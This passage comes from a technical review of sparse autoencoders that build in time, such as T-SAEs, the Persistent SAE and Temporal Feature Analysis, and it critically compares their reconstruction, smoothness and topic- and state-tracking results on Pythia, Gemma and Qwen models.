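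Several of these latents were obviously related to harm, with descriptions such as "crime and malicious activities", "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions" and "etiquette and social behavior guidelines". Others had no obvious connection to harm, such as "transition words and phrases", "legal and formal language" and "quotes and speech". The Matryoshka SAE instead produced latents such as "specific bicycle components", which were of little help.

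The unexpected latents were related to response length. In the first 1,000 pairs, rejected responses averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8. Raters often had to choose between a harmful answer and a useless one, and tended to prefer the useless one, which was often a single irrelevant sentence. The latents for formal language and quotation correlated more strongly with the difference in length than the latents about harm did.

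It is less clear why a latent's average activation over a response should depend on the response's length, because averaging removes the direct effect of having more tokens. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to content, since the longer responses contained more quotations, references and formal prose. A latent that becomes more active further into a text would also have a higher average in longer responses, whatever they are about. Comparing only the first 20 tokens of each response would help to separate the effects of content and position.

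The T-SAE usefully drew attention to a flaw in the data that could teach a model to prefer short, unhelpful answers. The latents that pointed to this flaw describe what kind of text a response is, and they needn't track anything that changes while the model writes it.

### What happened when others trained T-SAEs

In the abstract of the conference version, Bhalla and colleagues conclude that T-SAEs "recover smoother, more coherent semantic concepts without sacrificing reconstruction quality", and do so without labels. They also report better steering (changing a model's output by increasing a latent's activation). They don't claim to have found evolving state. They suggest using the latents as "state" trackers in future work, to detect significant changes in a model's behaviour.

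Luo and colleagues trained their own T-SAEs on the same two models and layers, as baselines for the Persistent SAE. Reconstruction was again close to that of the other SAEs. The T-SAEs explained 93% of the variance on Pythia and 70% on Gemma, compared with 94% and 73% for BatchTopK. But only 79% of their latents were ever active on Pythia and 75% on Gemma, compared with 91% and 92% for BatchTopK. In the original study, the T-SAE had a larger share of active latents than BatchTopK on both models. The lower share in Luo and colleagues' T-SAEs could come from training, because they matched the number of tokens processed, which may have given the T-SAE only half as many to reconstruct.

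The smoothness scores agree with the original on Gemma and reverse it on Pythia.

| Model | Group | Original T-SAE | Retrained T-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | High-level | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| | Low-level | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | High-level | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | Low-level | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If the Pythia scores are reported correctly, the contrastive loss did not make the latents it applies to smoother than the rest. However, swapping the two retrained Pythia scores would give 0.11 and 0.18, very close to the original 0.09 and 0.17. Luo and colleagues don't comment on the reversal, and elsewhere in the paper they describe the T-SAE's high-level latents as smooth by design, so it is plausible that the two numbers were transposed. Until someone checks this, the Pythia scores are weak evidence against the T-SAE.

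A more serious doubt comes from Luo and colleagues, who applied their measure of empirical persistence, $R_j(\tau)$, to the T-SAE's latents. The measure tracks the component of the hidden state along a latent's direction after the latent has been active. It did not clearly separate the high-level and low-level groups, so the high-level latents, which should capture the slow signals, did not reliably correspond to signals that last longer in the model.

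This is consistent with the smoothness results. The contrastive loss acts on activations, whereas $R_j(\tau)$ depends on the latent's direction in the hidden state, which only the reconstruction loss trains directly. For example, a low-level latent for the phrase "D minor" might be active at two tokens in an article, yet the hidden state's component along its direction could stay high throughout because the article is about music. So the T-SAE can have steadier latents in one group without having sorted the model's underlying signals by how long they last.

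Luo and colleagues also repeated the t-SNE maps, using questions from five MMLU subjects. On Pythia, they found only limited separation by subject in the high-level group, where Bhalla and colleagues had found strong clusters. On Gemma, European history was separate, but abstract algebra, astronomy, business ethics and computer security were mixed together. t-SNE maps depend on the chosen questions and settings, so it is hard to judge how much the disagreement matters.

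One test used a single text spliced together from one sentence on each of four subjects. It measured how much more similar tokens were within a sentence than across sentences, after subtracting the average vector for the whole text. The gap was 0.14 for the T-SAE's high-level group, almost zero for BatchTopK and Matryoshka, and 0.57 for the slowest latents of the Persistent SAE. On this text, the T-SAE represented subject more consistently than the SAEs without a consistency objective, but the effect was modest and a single text can't show how general it is.

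### Results on a larger model

Wang and colleagues trained a T-SAE on a much larger model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, as a baseline for SAEs that encode whole passages. The T-SAE had 65,536 latents, with an average of 128 active at each token.

The T-SAE was better than BatchTopK at matching passages from the same document. The task was to find a passage's partner, which shared few words with it, among 749 candidates of equal length. The partner was among the five most similar candidates 64.1% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing. This supports the original finding that T-SAE latents carry information about a text as a whole, whether that is its subject, its source or something more specific.

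The T-SAE had a slight advantage in grouping scientific papers by field. Among the nearest neighbours of a paper's latents, 67.8% came from the same field, compared with 66.7% for BatchTopK. When neighbours from earlier years were used to predict the field of later papers, the T-SAE scored 74.4% and BatchTopK 74.5%. The T-SAE gained more clearly on the narrower task of recognising passages from the same document, as it did when Bhalla and colleagues increased the distance between paired tokens.

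Wang and colleagues also had a language model judge 1,000 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. A latent passed if one meaningful concept explained most of its strongest examples and no simple rule about wording did. In the T-SAE, 16.8% of latents passed, compared with 17.2% in the BatchTopK SAE. The T-SAE therefore showed no increase in meaningful latents, but the contrastive loss applies only to the high-level group, a fifth of its dictionary. If the loss had raised the proportion in that group from 17% to 30% and left the rest unchanged, the total would have risen by less than three percentage points, a difference that sampling error could easily hide.

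The least favourable result concerns types of reasoning such as planning, induction and backtracking (revising a plan after meeting an obstacle). For each type, Wang and colleagues selected the latent that best distinguished it. They then wrote passages that kept the reasoning but dropped its usual cue words, and others that did the reverse. On the original passages, the T-SAE had the highest detection rate of any SAE in the study. Without the cue words, both the T-SAE and BatchTopK detected under 5% of the backtracking passages.

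The combined score averages two rates: how often the latent is active on reasoning without cue words, and how often it is inactive on cue words without reasoning. The T-SAE scored 25.9% and BatchTopK 46.6%. A latent that was never active would score 50%, from 0% on the first rate and 100% on the second. The T-SAE's two rates add up to just under 52%, so its latents must have been active on at least 48% of the passages with cue words but no reasoning. On ordinary text, their thresholds allowed them to be active on at most 5% of documents.

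Wang and colleagues built the misleading passages around words that had activated the BatchTopK and T-SAE latents. This makes the test harder for those two SAEs than for SAEs that encode whole passages, but it doesn't explain why the T-SAE did worse than BatchTopK. The scoring rule, which takes the highest activation at any token, doesn't seem to explain it either. When they averaged over blocks of 128 tokens instead, the T-SAE's results changed by no more than five points.

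The result is surprising because the design was intended to make latents depend less on single words. However, it is based on one latent for each of five types of reasoning. The search covered the whole dictionary, so some or all of these latents may have come from the low-level group, which training does not reward for persistence.

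## What appears when each latent learns its own timescale?

Before training a T-SAE, researchers must decide how many latents should persist, and Bhalla and colleagues chose 20% of the dictionary. The Persistent SAE instead gives every latent a small memory, and training sets how quickly each memory fades. Luo and colleagues use no contrastive loss or other reward for similarity between tokens, so a latent should learn a longer memory only if this helps the SAE reconstruct hidden states.

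### One decaying memory per latent

At token $t$, the encoder produces a sparse activation $a_{j,t}$ for each latent $j$, just as in a BatchTopK SAE. The latent then mixes this activation with what is left from the previous token:

$$h_{j,t} = \lambda_j\, h_{j,t-1} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_{j,t}$$

Luo and colleagues call $h_{j,t}$ the latent's persistent state. We call it the latent's memory to avoid confusion with the language model's own hidden states. The decoder takes the memories as input instead of the activations, so the reconstruction is $\hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,h_t + b_{\text{dec}}$. Every memory starts each 256-token training sequence at zero.

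The update is an exponential moving average, a common way of smoothing a series of measurements. An activation from $k$ tokens ago has weight $(1-\lambda_j)\lambda_j^k$. Suppose a latent has activation 4 at the first and fourth tokens and 0 at the others. Its memory then depends on $\lambda$ as follows.

| $\lambda$ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
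| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the design is an ordinary SAE. The factor $(1-\lambda)$ stops memories from growing without limit, so a latent with a constant activation of 4 settles at 4 whatever its $\lambda$. The factor also delays slow latents. At $\lambda = 0.9$, only a tenth of a new activation reaches the decoder at the token where it occurs.

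### Why reconstruction can lengthen or shorten a memory

Let $r_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$ be what the reconstruction misses at token $t$, and let $w_j$ be the latent's column in the decoder. If we treat the previous memory as fixed, training moves $\lambda_j$ in proportion to

$$(w_j \cdot r_t)\,(h_{j,t-1} - a_{j,t})$$

Suppose a latent for music was active at the last token and is inactive now, but the hidden state still has a component along its direction. The reconstruction contains too little of that direction and the old memory is larger than the new activation, so both factors are positive and $\lambda$ rises. For a latent about the word "key", the component usually disappears at the next token. The leftover memory then makes the reconstruction too large along that direction, so the first factor becomes negative and $\lambda$ falls. $\lambda$ also falls when a latent switches on abruptly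 and its memory rises too slowly to match.

An SAE can also use memory to get around the limit on active latents. In the first section's toy example, a limit of two removed the "children's story" latent and raised the error from 0.02 to 0.86. If that latent had $\lambda = 0.9$ and a memory of 1 from the previous token, it would contribute 0.9 without counting toward the limit, and the error would drop to about 0.01 (assuming the other two latents have no memory). Memory lowers the error here even though the current hidden state already contains the information. A high $\lambda$ therefore shows that a component lasts in the hidden states, but not necessarily that the SAE has recovered something the current hidden state lacks.

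Learning a timescale for each latent answers much of the objection to a fixed high-level group. Luo and colleagues tested how much the separate coefficients matter by making latents share them. With one $\lambda$ for the whole dictionary, the value settled near 0.04, which is almost no memory. With 100 shared values, the 95th percentile of $\lambda$ across latents was about 0.18, and with one value per latent it rose to 0.44. The median hardly changed once there were at least ten values. Most latents do best with a short memory, and only separate coefficients let a minority have a longer one.

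Researchers still choose the form of the decay in advance and decide which latents count as "slow" or "fast." Luo and colleagues call the 1% of latents with the highest $\lambda$ "slow" and the 50% with the lowest $\lambda$ "fast." They set these cutoffs after training, so the cutoffs affect the analysis but not the dictionary.

### How long the memories last

A value of $\lambda$ is easier to judge as a half-life, the number of tokens after which an activation's contribution has halved:

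$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \lambda}$$

| Latent | $\lambda$ | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Median latent, Pythia-160M | about 0.13 | 0.3 |
| 95th percentile, Pythia-160M | about 0.44 | 0.8 |
| Slowest example given for Pythia-160M | 0.703 | 2 |
| Slowest example given for Gemma-2-2B | 0.918 | 8 |
| Highest value the design permits | 0.999 | 693 |

These memories are very short. Even the Gemma example keeps only 6% of an activation after 32 tokens and 0.02% after 100. If such a latent stays high over a long passage, the encoder must keep reactivating it, which can happen only if later hidden states still contain something that triggers it. In their study of prompt injection, Luo and colleagues give repeated activation and the decaying memory itself as the two likely sources of the long-lasting signals.

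Initialisation had little effect on the learned $\lambda$ values. Luo and colleagues started every $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and also tried two random schemes. The medians after training were all between 0.134 and 0.142. Sequence length made a small difference. With 32-token sequences, the median was 0.122 and the 95th percentile 0.394, while 512-token sequences gave 0.151 and 0.502. They conclude that the timescales are stable, which seems right, though a 512-token sequence adds little when the memory's half-life is below one token.

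The example latents for Pythia don't quite fit these distributions. Luo and colleagues place all five in the slowest 1%, but three have a $\lambda$ between 0.369 and 0.381, below the 95th percentile they report for the same model. The examples may come from a different training run. If not, those three are only moderately slow for this dictionary.

Larger language models produced slower latents. The median was 0.125 for Pythia-160M and 0.338 for Pythia-12B, and the rank correlation between median and model size was 0.93 across ten models from three families. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models track longer dependencies. Another possible explanation is that every SAE had the same budget of 16,384 latents, with about 20 active per token, so the SAEs for larger models probably had to leave out more of each hidden state and had more to gain from carrying latents over. Repeating the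 comparison with a budget that grows with the model would help to decide between these explanations.

### Reconstruction and explanations

Far more latents have an active memory than the encoder selects at each token. On Pythia, about 22 latents were newly active at each token, but 476 had a memory above zero; on Gemma, the figures were 23 and 560. About half of the total size of the memories on Pythia, and 65% to 70% on Gemma, was left over from the previous token. In a long text, that share is roughly the average $\lambda$ weighted by the size of each memory. Since the unweighted median $\lambda$ on Pythia is 0.13, a small number of slow latents must hold much of the total.

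The extra values do not improve reconstruction. The Persistent SAE explained 93.3% of the variance on Pythia and 72.5% on Gemma, compared with 93.1% and 72.9% for BatchTopK in the same evaluation. When Luo and colleagues let each decoder read only the 20 largest values at a token, the Persistent SAE fell to 92.1% and 68.9%, below BatchTopK's 92.9% and 71.7%. The hundreds of small leftover values therefore contribute little. However, the 20 largest values can also come from earlier tokens, so this comparison limits what the decoder reads without removing the memory.

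Variance-explained scores on Pythia also call for some caution. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held about 93% of the variance in a middle layer of Pythia-160M, because a few entries take extremely large values. An SAE can score well by reconstructing that direction and still miss a lot elsewhere. Luo and colleagues left out the first position of each sequence, where such values often occur, so the problem may be smaller in their data. Still, two dictionaries that tie on this measure may not preserve the same content.

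Slow latents were harder to explain: a language model's descriptions predicted their activity less accurately than that of fast latents.

| SAE and latents | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent SAE, slow | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Persistent SAE, fast | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BatchTopK, all | 0.91 | 0.87 |

This test used activations at single tokens, so it didn't measure how well a description fits the memory that the decoder reads. A latent about cosmology might be active at scattered, hard-to-predict tokens, while its memory stays high throughout an article about the early universe. Consistent with this, the faster latents were active unusually often at nouns, and the slower ones at punctuation and conjunctions, where earlier research found that models gather information about the preceding text. But knowing that a latent is often active at commas reveals little about what it encodes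 there.

### Smoothness that comes from averaging

On the smoothness score from the T-SAE study, where lower means smoother, the slow latents look excellent. But the equation guarantees some of this. Rearranging the update gives

$$h_{j,t} - h_{j,t-1} = (1 - \lambda_j)\,(a_{j,t} - h_{j,t-1})$$

At $\lambda = 0.9$, an isolated activation changes the memory by only a tenth of the activation's size, so Luo and colleagues scored the activations separately.

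| Latents | What the score measures | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Memory | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Slow | Activation at each token | 0.206 | 0.263 |
| Fast | Memory | 0.195 | 0.175 |
| Fast | Activation at each token | 0.215 | 0.202 |
| BatchTopK | Activation at each token | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Before averaging, the slow latents are rougher than those of an ordinary SAE. Averaging reduces Gemma's roughness score by a factor of almost eight, about what we would expect for isolated activations with $\lambda$ near 0.87. The same averaging would smooth a random series, so the low scores don't show that the encoder found slowly changing signals.

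The high scores also don't prove that the encoder's output is erratic, because the score depends on scale. A slow latent may need large activations because so little of each one reaches the decoder immediately. A measure that ignores scale, such as the correlation between activations at neighbouring tokens, would be more informative. Luo and colleagues have some evidence that the learned timescales match the hidden states. Latents with a higher $\lambda$ also had higher empirical persistence, $R_j(\tau)$, which depends on the hidden states and doesn't involve the memories.

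### Which latents follow the subject?

The slow examples nearly all respond to topics. On Pythia, these topics include ethnic discrimination, population studies of cancer, high-performance cars, the weather and a branch of mathematics. On Gemma, they include cosmology, ethnic conflict, soil microbes in alpine meadows, and self-acceptance. The fast examples respond to strings such as "U.S. Pat. No.", the word "function" in JavaScript, or "In" at the start of a sentence.

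Luo and colleagues picked example latents with explanation scores above 0.85, which is higher than the average for slow latents on either model. This favours latents with one obvious subject. A latent that tracks, say, an object's location would probably score lower, because its strongest activations would come from unrelated stories about keys, letters and missing dogs.

They tested the slow latents more systematically on spliced text made from MMLU questions. A linear probe predicted the subject of the current segment at every token. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the probe ranks a token from a given subject above a token from another subject, so guessing gives 0.5. The test segments came from source documents not used to train the probe, so it could not succeed by recognising a particular question.

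Luo and colleagues then compared the Persistent SAE with simpler ways of adding memory. They kept the encoder of the BatchTopK SAE for Gemma unchanged and averaged its activations over time. One version gave every latent the same fixed $\lambda$, and another learned a separate $\lambda$ for each latent. The variance figures for both versions come from decoders refitted to the averaged activations.

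| Representation | Order of latents | Variance explained | AUC, 1% of latents | AUC, all latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Random | 73% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with $\lambda = 0.5$ | Random | 66% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with $\lambda = 0.9$ | Random | 33% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with $\lambda = 0.99$ | Random | 12% | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| BatchTopK, $\lambda$ learned afterwards | Slowest first | 73% | 0.56 | 0.81 |
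| Persistent SAE | Random | 73% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | Slowest first | 73% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With the whole dictionary available, a plain moving average of an ordinary SAE's latents identified the subject better than the Persistent SAE did (0.91 against 0.83). A single token often gives only weak evidence of its subject, and an average combines evidence from several tokens. Delisle and Tan found a similar benefit from averaging when they used ordinary SAEs to classify the sentiment, emotion or news category of short texts. With 20 latents, averaging over up to 64 tokens gave 80.5% accuracy on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 71.5% from the last token alone. On Pythia-160M, the figures were 73.7% and 55.9%.

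The average at $\lambda = 0.99$ has a half-life of about 69 tokens, compared with 7 at $\lambda = 0.9$, so it carries more of the old subject into each new segment. That probably explains its lower AUC. The slower average also ruins reconstruction, because a single long timescale blurs the latents for individual words.

The Persistent SAE's main advantage is that it concentrates information about the subject in a few latents. Its slowest 164 latents, 1% of the dictionary, reached 0.80, almost as high as all 16,384 together. Luo and colleagues report that ranking latents by $\lambda$ was nearly as efficient as choosing them using subject labels. Someone inspecting a model can therefore get a short list of latents to read without labeling any text.

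However, the 0.64 baseline for fixed averaging used a random 1% of latents. Choosing latents at random from the Persistent SAE gave only 0.56, so much of the gap between 0.80 and 0.64 comes from ranking the latents well. An ordinary SAE's latents could also be ranked, for example by $R_j(\tau)$, which needs no labels. Averaging the top 1% by that ranking would be a stronger baseline, but Luo and colleagues don't include it.

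Learning $\lambda$ after training the encoder did not produce the same concentration. The slowest 1% of latents scored 0.56, and Luo and colleagues conclude that the encoder and the timescales must be trained together. That is plausible, because training an encoder without memory does not reward latents for being useful later. But they fitted the added timescales on only 890,000 tokens, three times over, while the Persistent SAE trained on about 500 million, which could explain some of the difference.

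### Behaviour when the subject changes

In the text that Luo and colleagues spliced from four sentences, the similarity of the slow latents' memories was 0.57 higher within sentences than across them. Before averaging, the similarity of the same latents' activations was only 0.03 higher, with an average of 0.17 within sentences and 0.14 across them.

They take this as evidence that accumulating weak activations produces a representation of the subject. However, averaging makes nearby tokens similar for any input. Even if a latent's activations at different tokens were unrelated, its memories $k$ tokens apart would have a correlation of $\lambda^k$. For four sentences of 20 tokens each, with the same subtraction of the overall mean, unrelated activations would give an expected gap of about 0.55 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 0.42 at $\lambda = 0.85$. A gap of 0.57 is therefore close to what memory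 alone can produce. The T-SAE's smaller gap of 0.14 on this text isn't directly comparable, because a T-SAE has no memory that could create a gap.

This criticism doesn't apply to the subject probe. Averaging can make neighbouring tokens similar, but it can help a probe recognise the subject of an unseen document only if the activations contain some information about subject.

The most careful of these tests used groups of latents. For each latent in the Persistent SAE, Luo and colleagues found the eight others most often active within 16 tokens of it, relative to chance. Some of these groups had clear themes, such as sports, clinical studies and family. They then followed each 256-token segment of MMLU questions with a new document, once on the same subject and once on a different one.

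On Gemma, the partners of latents that had been active in the first segment were more active in the new document if it continued the subject. The difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. It was smaller for the original latents and absent for random latents with similar $\lambda$ and activity rates.

The remaining explanation is that topic, or something that goes with it such as a subject's typical vocabulary, keeps activating the same family of latents. Both continuations begin a new document, so a latent tied to one particular document would not be more active when the subject is shared. Position is the same in both cases and both texts are exam questions, so neither position nor question format can explain the difference. Leftover memory can't explain a difference 200 tokens after the switch when half-lives are only a few tokens long.

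There is a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to find topics in averaged representations. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, derive the ordinary SAE objective from a model in which topics add up to form a document's embedding, a single vector for the whole text. Their result doesn't apply directly to hidden states at single tokens. But a moving average over many tokens is closer to a summary of a passage, because content that recurs contributes more to the average than content that occurs once.

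### Could a decaying memory follow a moving key?

In Mia's story, the key is in the kitchen at token 7 and moves to the attic at token 15. Suppose the Persistent SAE has one latent for each room, both with $\lambda = 0.918$, and each activates once, with equal strength, when the story names its room. At the last token, the attic memory has decayed to 21% of its initial value and the kitchen memory to 11%. The attic memory is about twice as strong, and that ratio will stay the same because both memories decay at the same rate.

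Tracking an evolving state requires holding a value for as long as it is true and then replacing it. The Persistent SAE has no operation for replacement, because each latent carries forward only its own activations, activations are never negative, and $\lambda$ is the same at every token. New information about the attic therefore can't clear the activation carried forward from the kitchen. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out direct interactions between latents. They tried adding links between latents to the reconstruction of an ordinary SAE, and links to latents with similar directions helped more than links to latents that tend to be active together. That test measured average reconstruction error, which would change little if one fact occasionally replaced another.

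The latents could still track the key's location if the language model's hidden states after token 15 all encoded that the key is in the attic. The encoder could then keep activating the attic latent and let the kitchen latent fade. The memory would track an evolving state, but an ordinary SAE could in principle recover the same information at each token, and the memory would mainly make the activations steadier.

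If the model instead stores the key's location at the word "attic" and retrieves it later by attention, the memory would still contain the location at tokens where the hidden state doesn't. A probe could then read the location from the memory at those tokens. Reconstruction training discourages this because information in the memory that is missing from the hidden state adds error, but it does so only on average over all the texts in which the latent is active.

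Luo and colleagues label the slow latents by topic, and their experiments with those labels support the view that the latents track topics and that memory accounts for much of their smoothness. They did not test a fact that changes while the topic stays the same. Such a test could separate the model's state from the SAE's memory by resetting every memory to zero just before the probed token. Anything the probe can still read must then come from the current hidden state.

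## What appears when the dictionary predicts from context or encodes whole passages?

In the Persistent SAE, an old value fades at a fixed rate and nothing can overwrite it. Attention is more flexible because it can draw on different earlier tokens each time. Lubana and colleagues use it in Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), which rebuilds part of each hidden state from earlier ones and uses a sparse code for the rest. (In the conference version, they call it "Temporal SAE", which is also the name of the T-SAE.) Wang and colleagues instead average the hidden states of a whole passage and give the passage a single code. Neither design rewards neighbouring tokens for having similar latents.

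### Splitting a hidden state in two

TFA has one dictionary $D$, with a column for the direction of each latent, and two codes that share it:

$$\hat{x}_t = D\,(p_t + n_t)$$

The predicted code $p_t$ comes from attention over earlier tokens. Let $u_s = \phi(D^\top x_s)$ be the hidden state at token $s$ expressed in terms of the dictionary, where $\phi$ is a simple learned function. Written as ordinary attention, the predicted code is

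$$p_t = \sum_{s<t} a_{ts}\, V u_s$$

where $V$ is a learned matrix. The weights $a_{ts}$ are positive, add up to one, and are largest for the earlier tokens that best match the current one. The novel code $n_t$ is an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK code for what remains:

$$n_t = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D p_t)\big)$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping $n_t$ sparse. Nothing limits the number of active latents in $p_t$.

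The "predicted" code $p_t$ is the part of the current hidden state that a weighted average of earlier hidden states can reproduce. Because the current hidden state helps to choose the weights, $p_t$ is not a forecast made before the token arrives.

The split responds to the argument, described earlier, that standard SAEs assume independence over time. Lubana and colleagues infer from this assumption that the number of active latents should follow the same distribution at every token. They contrast this with hidden states, which seem to become denser as a text goes on. An earlier version of the study reports that SAE reconstruction gets worse over time.

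The argument shows that a standard SAE does not account for persistence, but not that it discourages it. TFA can represent persistent information without using the sparse budget, as long as attention can copy that information from earlier tokens. It assumes independence only for the novel code, and Lubana and colleagues concede that this assumption may also be wrong.

### What each part reconstructs

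Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and several standard SAEs on one billion tokens of hidden states from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. TFA reconstructed about as well as BatchTopK, but its two parts contributed very differently.

| Text | Predicted part's share of length | Variance explained by predicted part | By novel part | By both | By BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 76% | 11% | 64% | 73% | 72% |
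| Web pages | 81% | 17% | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Code | 74% | 14% | 65% | 75% | 75% |

The predicted part supplies most of the reconstruction's length but explains little of its variance. Lubana and colleagues attribute this to a slow contextual signal, which matters most for the average error. A component common to nearly all hidden states would produce the same pattern, since it would add length without adding variance. The predicted part could get this component from any earlier token, and the published equations have no constant offset to absorb it. So the predicted part's 80% share of the length does not mean that 80% of the information in a hidden state comes from context.

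The predicted code uses about 2,000 latents, and the novel code mostly uses a different 8,000. Within a text, the predicted codes occupy only 20 to 30 effective dimensions, compared with about 400 for the novel codes. Many of the predicted code's latents therefore rise and fall together, and reading one alone would give little idea of what the code contains, so the experiments treat the predicted code as a whole vector rather than interpreting its latents individually.

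### The cost of attention

Attention adds about 1.07 billion parameters to the TFA that Luo and colleagues trained with 16,384 latents. This matches four square matrices with 16,384 rows each, the usual number in an attention layer. The additional parameters make this TFA 43 times the size of a standard SAE for Pythia-160M and nearly seven times the size of Pythia-160M itself. A smaller version may work as well, since Lubana and colleagues found similar reconstruction when they reduced the dimensions of the attention matrices. That result makes sense if the predicted code needs only a few dozen directions.

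Luo and colleagues also found that TFA's reconstruction was worse than the original study had reported. TFA explained 91% of the variance on Pythia and 62% on Gemma, compared with 93% and 73% for BatchTopK. When they kept only the 20 entries of TFA's combined code that contributed most, TFA's figures dropped to 24% and 29%. Even with 320 entries, TFA reached only 70% and 37%.

The test with 20 entries is a poor measure of how much information TFA holds. The combined code has about 2,660 non-zero entries per token on Pythia and 3,680 on Gemma, and training did not push the predicted code to concentrate its content in a few of them, whereas BatchTopK was trained to use 20. Luo and colleagues left TFA out of their main comparison because the usual SAE measures assume a sparse code. The test does show that a person could not understand TFA's reconstruction by reading a short list of latents.

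The eleven-point gap on Gemma with the full code is harder to dismiss, though it may come from training. Luo and colleagues trained on about half as many tokens as Lubana and colleagues, who report that the balance between the two codes is unstable during training. The novel code dominates early, and the predicted code takes over once the dictionary has improved. In some runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the novel code later took over again and left the predicted code useless. Switching from TopK to BatchTopK fixed this in the middle of the model but not in a deeper layer.

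### Event boundaries in stories

Lubana and colleagues first tested whether the predicted code follows slow changes. They split the model's hidden states on short stories into slow and fast components, counting oscillations with periods longer than roughly 20 tokens as slow. They then measured how closely the pattern of similarity between tokens in each code matches the pattern in each component, where 1 means the patterns are identical.

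| Code | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| TFA, predicted | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| TFA, novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

TFA therefore separates slow signals from fast ones without a reward for similarity between neighbours. But the predicted code is a weighted average, so it varies slowly regardless of its inputs.

The event test comes closer to measuring evolving state, because the correct label changes within the text. GPT-5 wrote 50 stories, most under 150 tokens, with abrupt shifts between events, and marked where each event began. Lubana and colleagues subtracted each story's average code, then compared the similarity of tokens within the same event with that of tokens from different events. The difference was much larger for the predicted code than for the novel code or the standard SAEs. They plot these results but do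 not give exact values in the text.

As with the Persistent SAE's memories, averaging alone would produce some of this gap. If attention gave every earlier token equal weight and the hidden states were unrelated, the averages at tokens $t$ and $t+k$ would still have a correlation of $\sqrt{t/(t+k)}$, or 0.91 for tokens 50 and 60. Tokens in the same event are usually closer together, so averaging raises their correlation more. Comparing pairs within an event to equally distant pairs across a boundary would remove this advantage.

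The similarity maps are better evidence because they show blocks that end near event boundaries, whereas equal attention weights would make similarity decline gradually. Attention must therefore be favouring tokens from the current event. Adding noise to the hidden states merged the blocks into larger ones, which Lubana and colleagues interpret as structure at several timescales. The predicted code also kept more of its accuracy under noise than the standard SAEs did, though averaging would cancel some random noise anyway.

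A particular fact can stay the same when the event changes. When Mia eats in the garden, a new event begins, but the key stays in the attic. A code that kept "the key is in the attic" across this boundary would make tokens from different events more alike, and so would score worse. A code scores better on this test if it follows the current scene, whose place, characters and vocabulary usually change together.

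### Sentences that force a second reading

A garden-path sentence leads the reader into a parse that later words rule out. In "The old man the boat", most people first read "old man" as a noun phrase, then realize that "man" is a verb and old people are crewing the boat. Lubana and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 50 such sentences and 50 controls without the ambiguity, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes over the subject, the verb and the object, and measured how similar these averages were.

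If a model keeps both parses available until the object arrives, the verb's code should be about as similar to the subject's in an ambiguous sentence as in its control, and more similar to the object's than to the subject's. The predicted code met this expectation. Its similarities were almost the same in both kinds of sentence, while the standard SAEs' similarities changed a lot. Clustering the predicted codes also grouped words according to the correct parse, whereas clusters from the standard SAEs followed the misleading one.

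Reading this as a record of the model revising its parse has two problems. First, a code that ignored the ambiguity would give the same similarities in both kinds of sentence. Second, the model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at "man" is identical whether the next words are "the boat" or "walked home". TFA uses only current and earlier hidden states, so its code at "man" cannot depend on those next words either. Any revision has to appear at later words, where averaging already makes the predicted code resemble the code at "man". A stronger test would hold the later words fixed, vary the earlier ones, and try to decode the role of "man" from the code at "boat".

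### A grid learned from the text

The most direct test of state uses the random walks over a grid of words described earlier. Lubana and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B 500-token walks over a three-by-three grid. A two-dimensional map of the predicted codes showed the grid's layout clearly, while maps of the novel codes and standard SAE codes showed it only in part. The layout could be inferred only from the text, so general knowledge about the words cannot explain the result.

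They then changed the code of the last token to match a different word on the grid. Changing the predicted code shifted the model's next-word predictions towards the neighbours of the chosen word for four of the nine words. Changing the novel code also worked for two of those four. None of the standard SAEs allowed such an edit. They report no rate for random changes of the same size, so it is hard to say how good four out of nine is.

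The experiment combines a constant layout with a position that changes at every step and can be identified from the current word alone. Mia's key is a harder case because the model must retain its location through many words that don't mention it, then update that location when the key moves.

### State and topic in the same code

Conversations give direct evidence that the predicted code holds context features. Lubana and colleagues mapped the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chats with an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. Only the predicted code separated the user's words from the assistant's, and it also arranged tokens in a smooth gradient from early to late. The speaker's identity is somewhat like an evolving state, since it changes and then holds for a whole turn. The gradient reflects token position, which is a context feature.

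The predicted code also holds topic, since attention can copy the topic from almost any earlier token of an article. Luo and colleagues tested the code on their text spliced from sentences on four subjects and found that it separated the subjects less clearly than the Persistent SAE's slow latents did. However, this was a single text, and both codes average over time.

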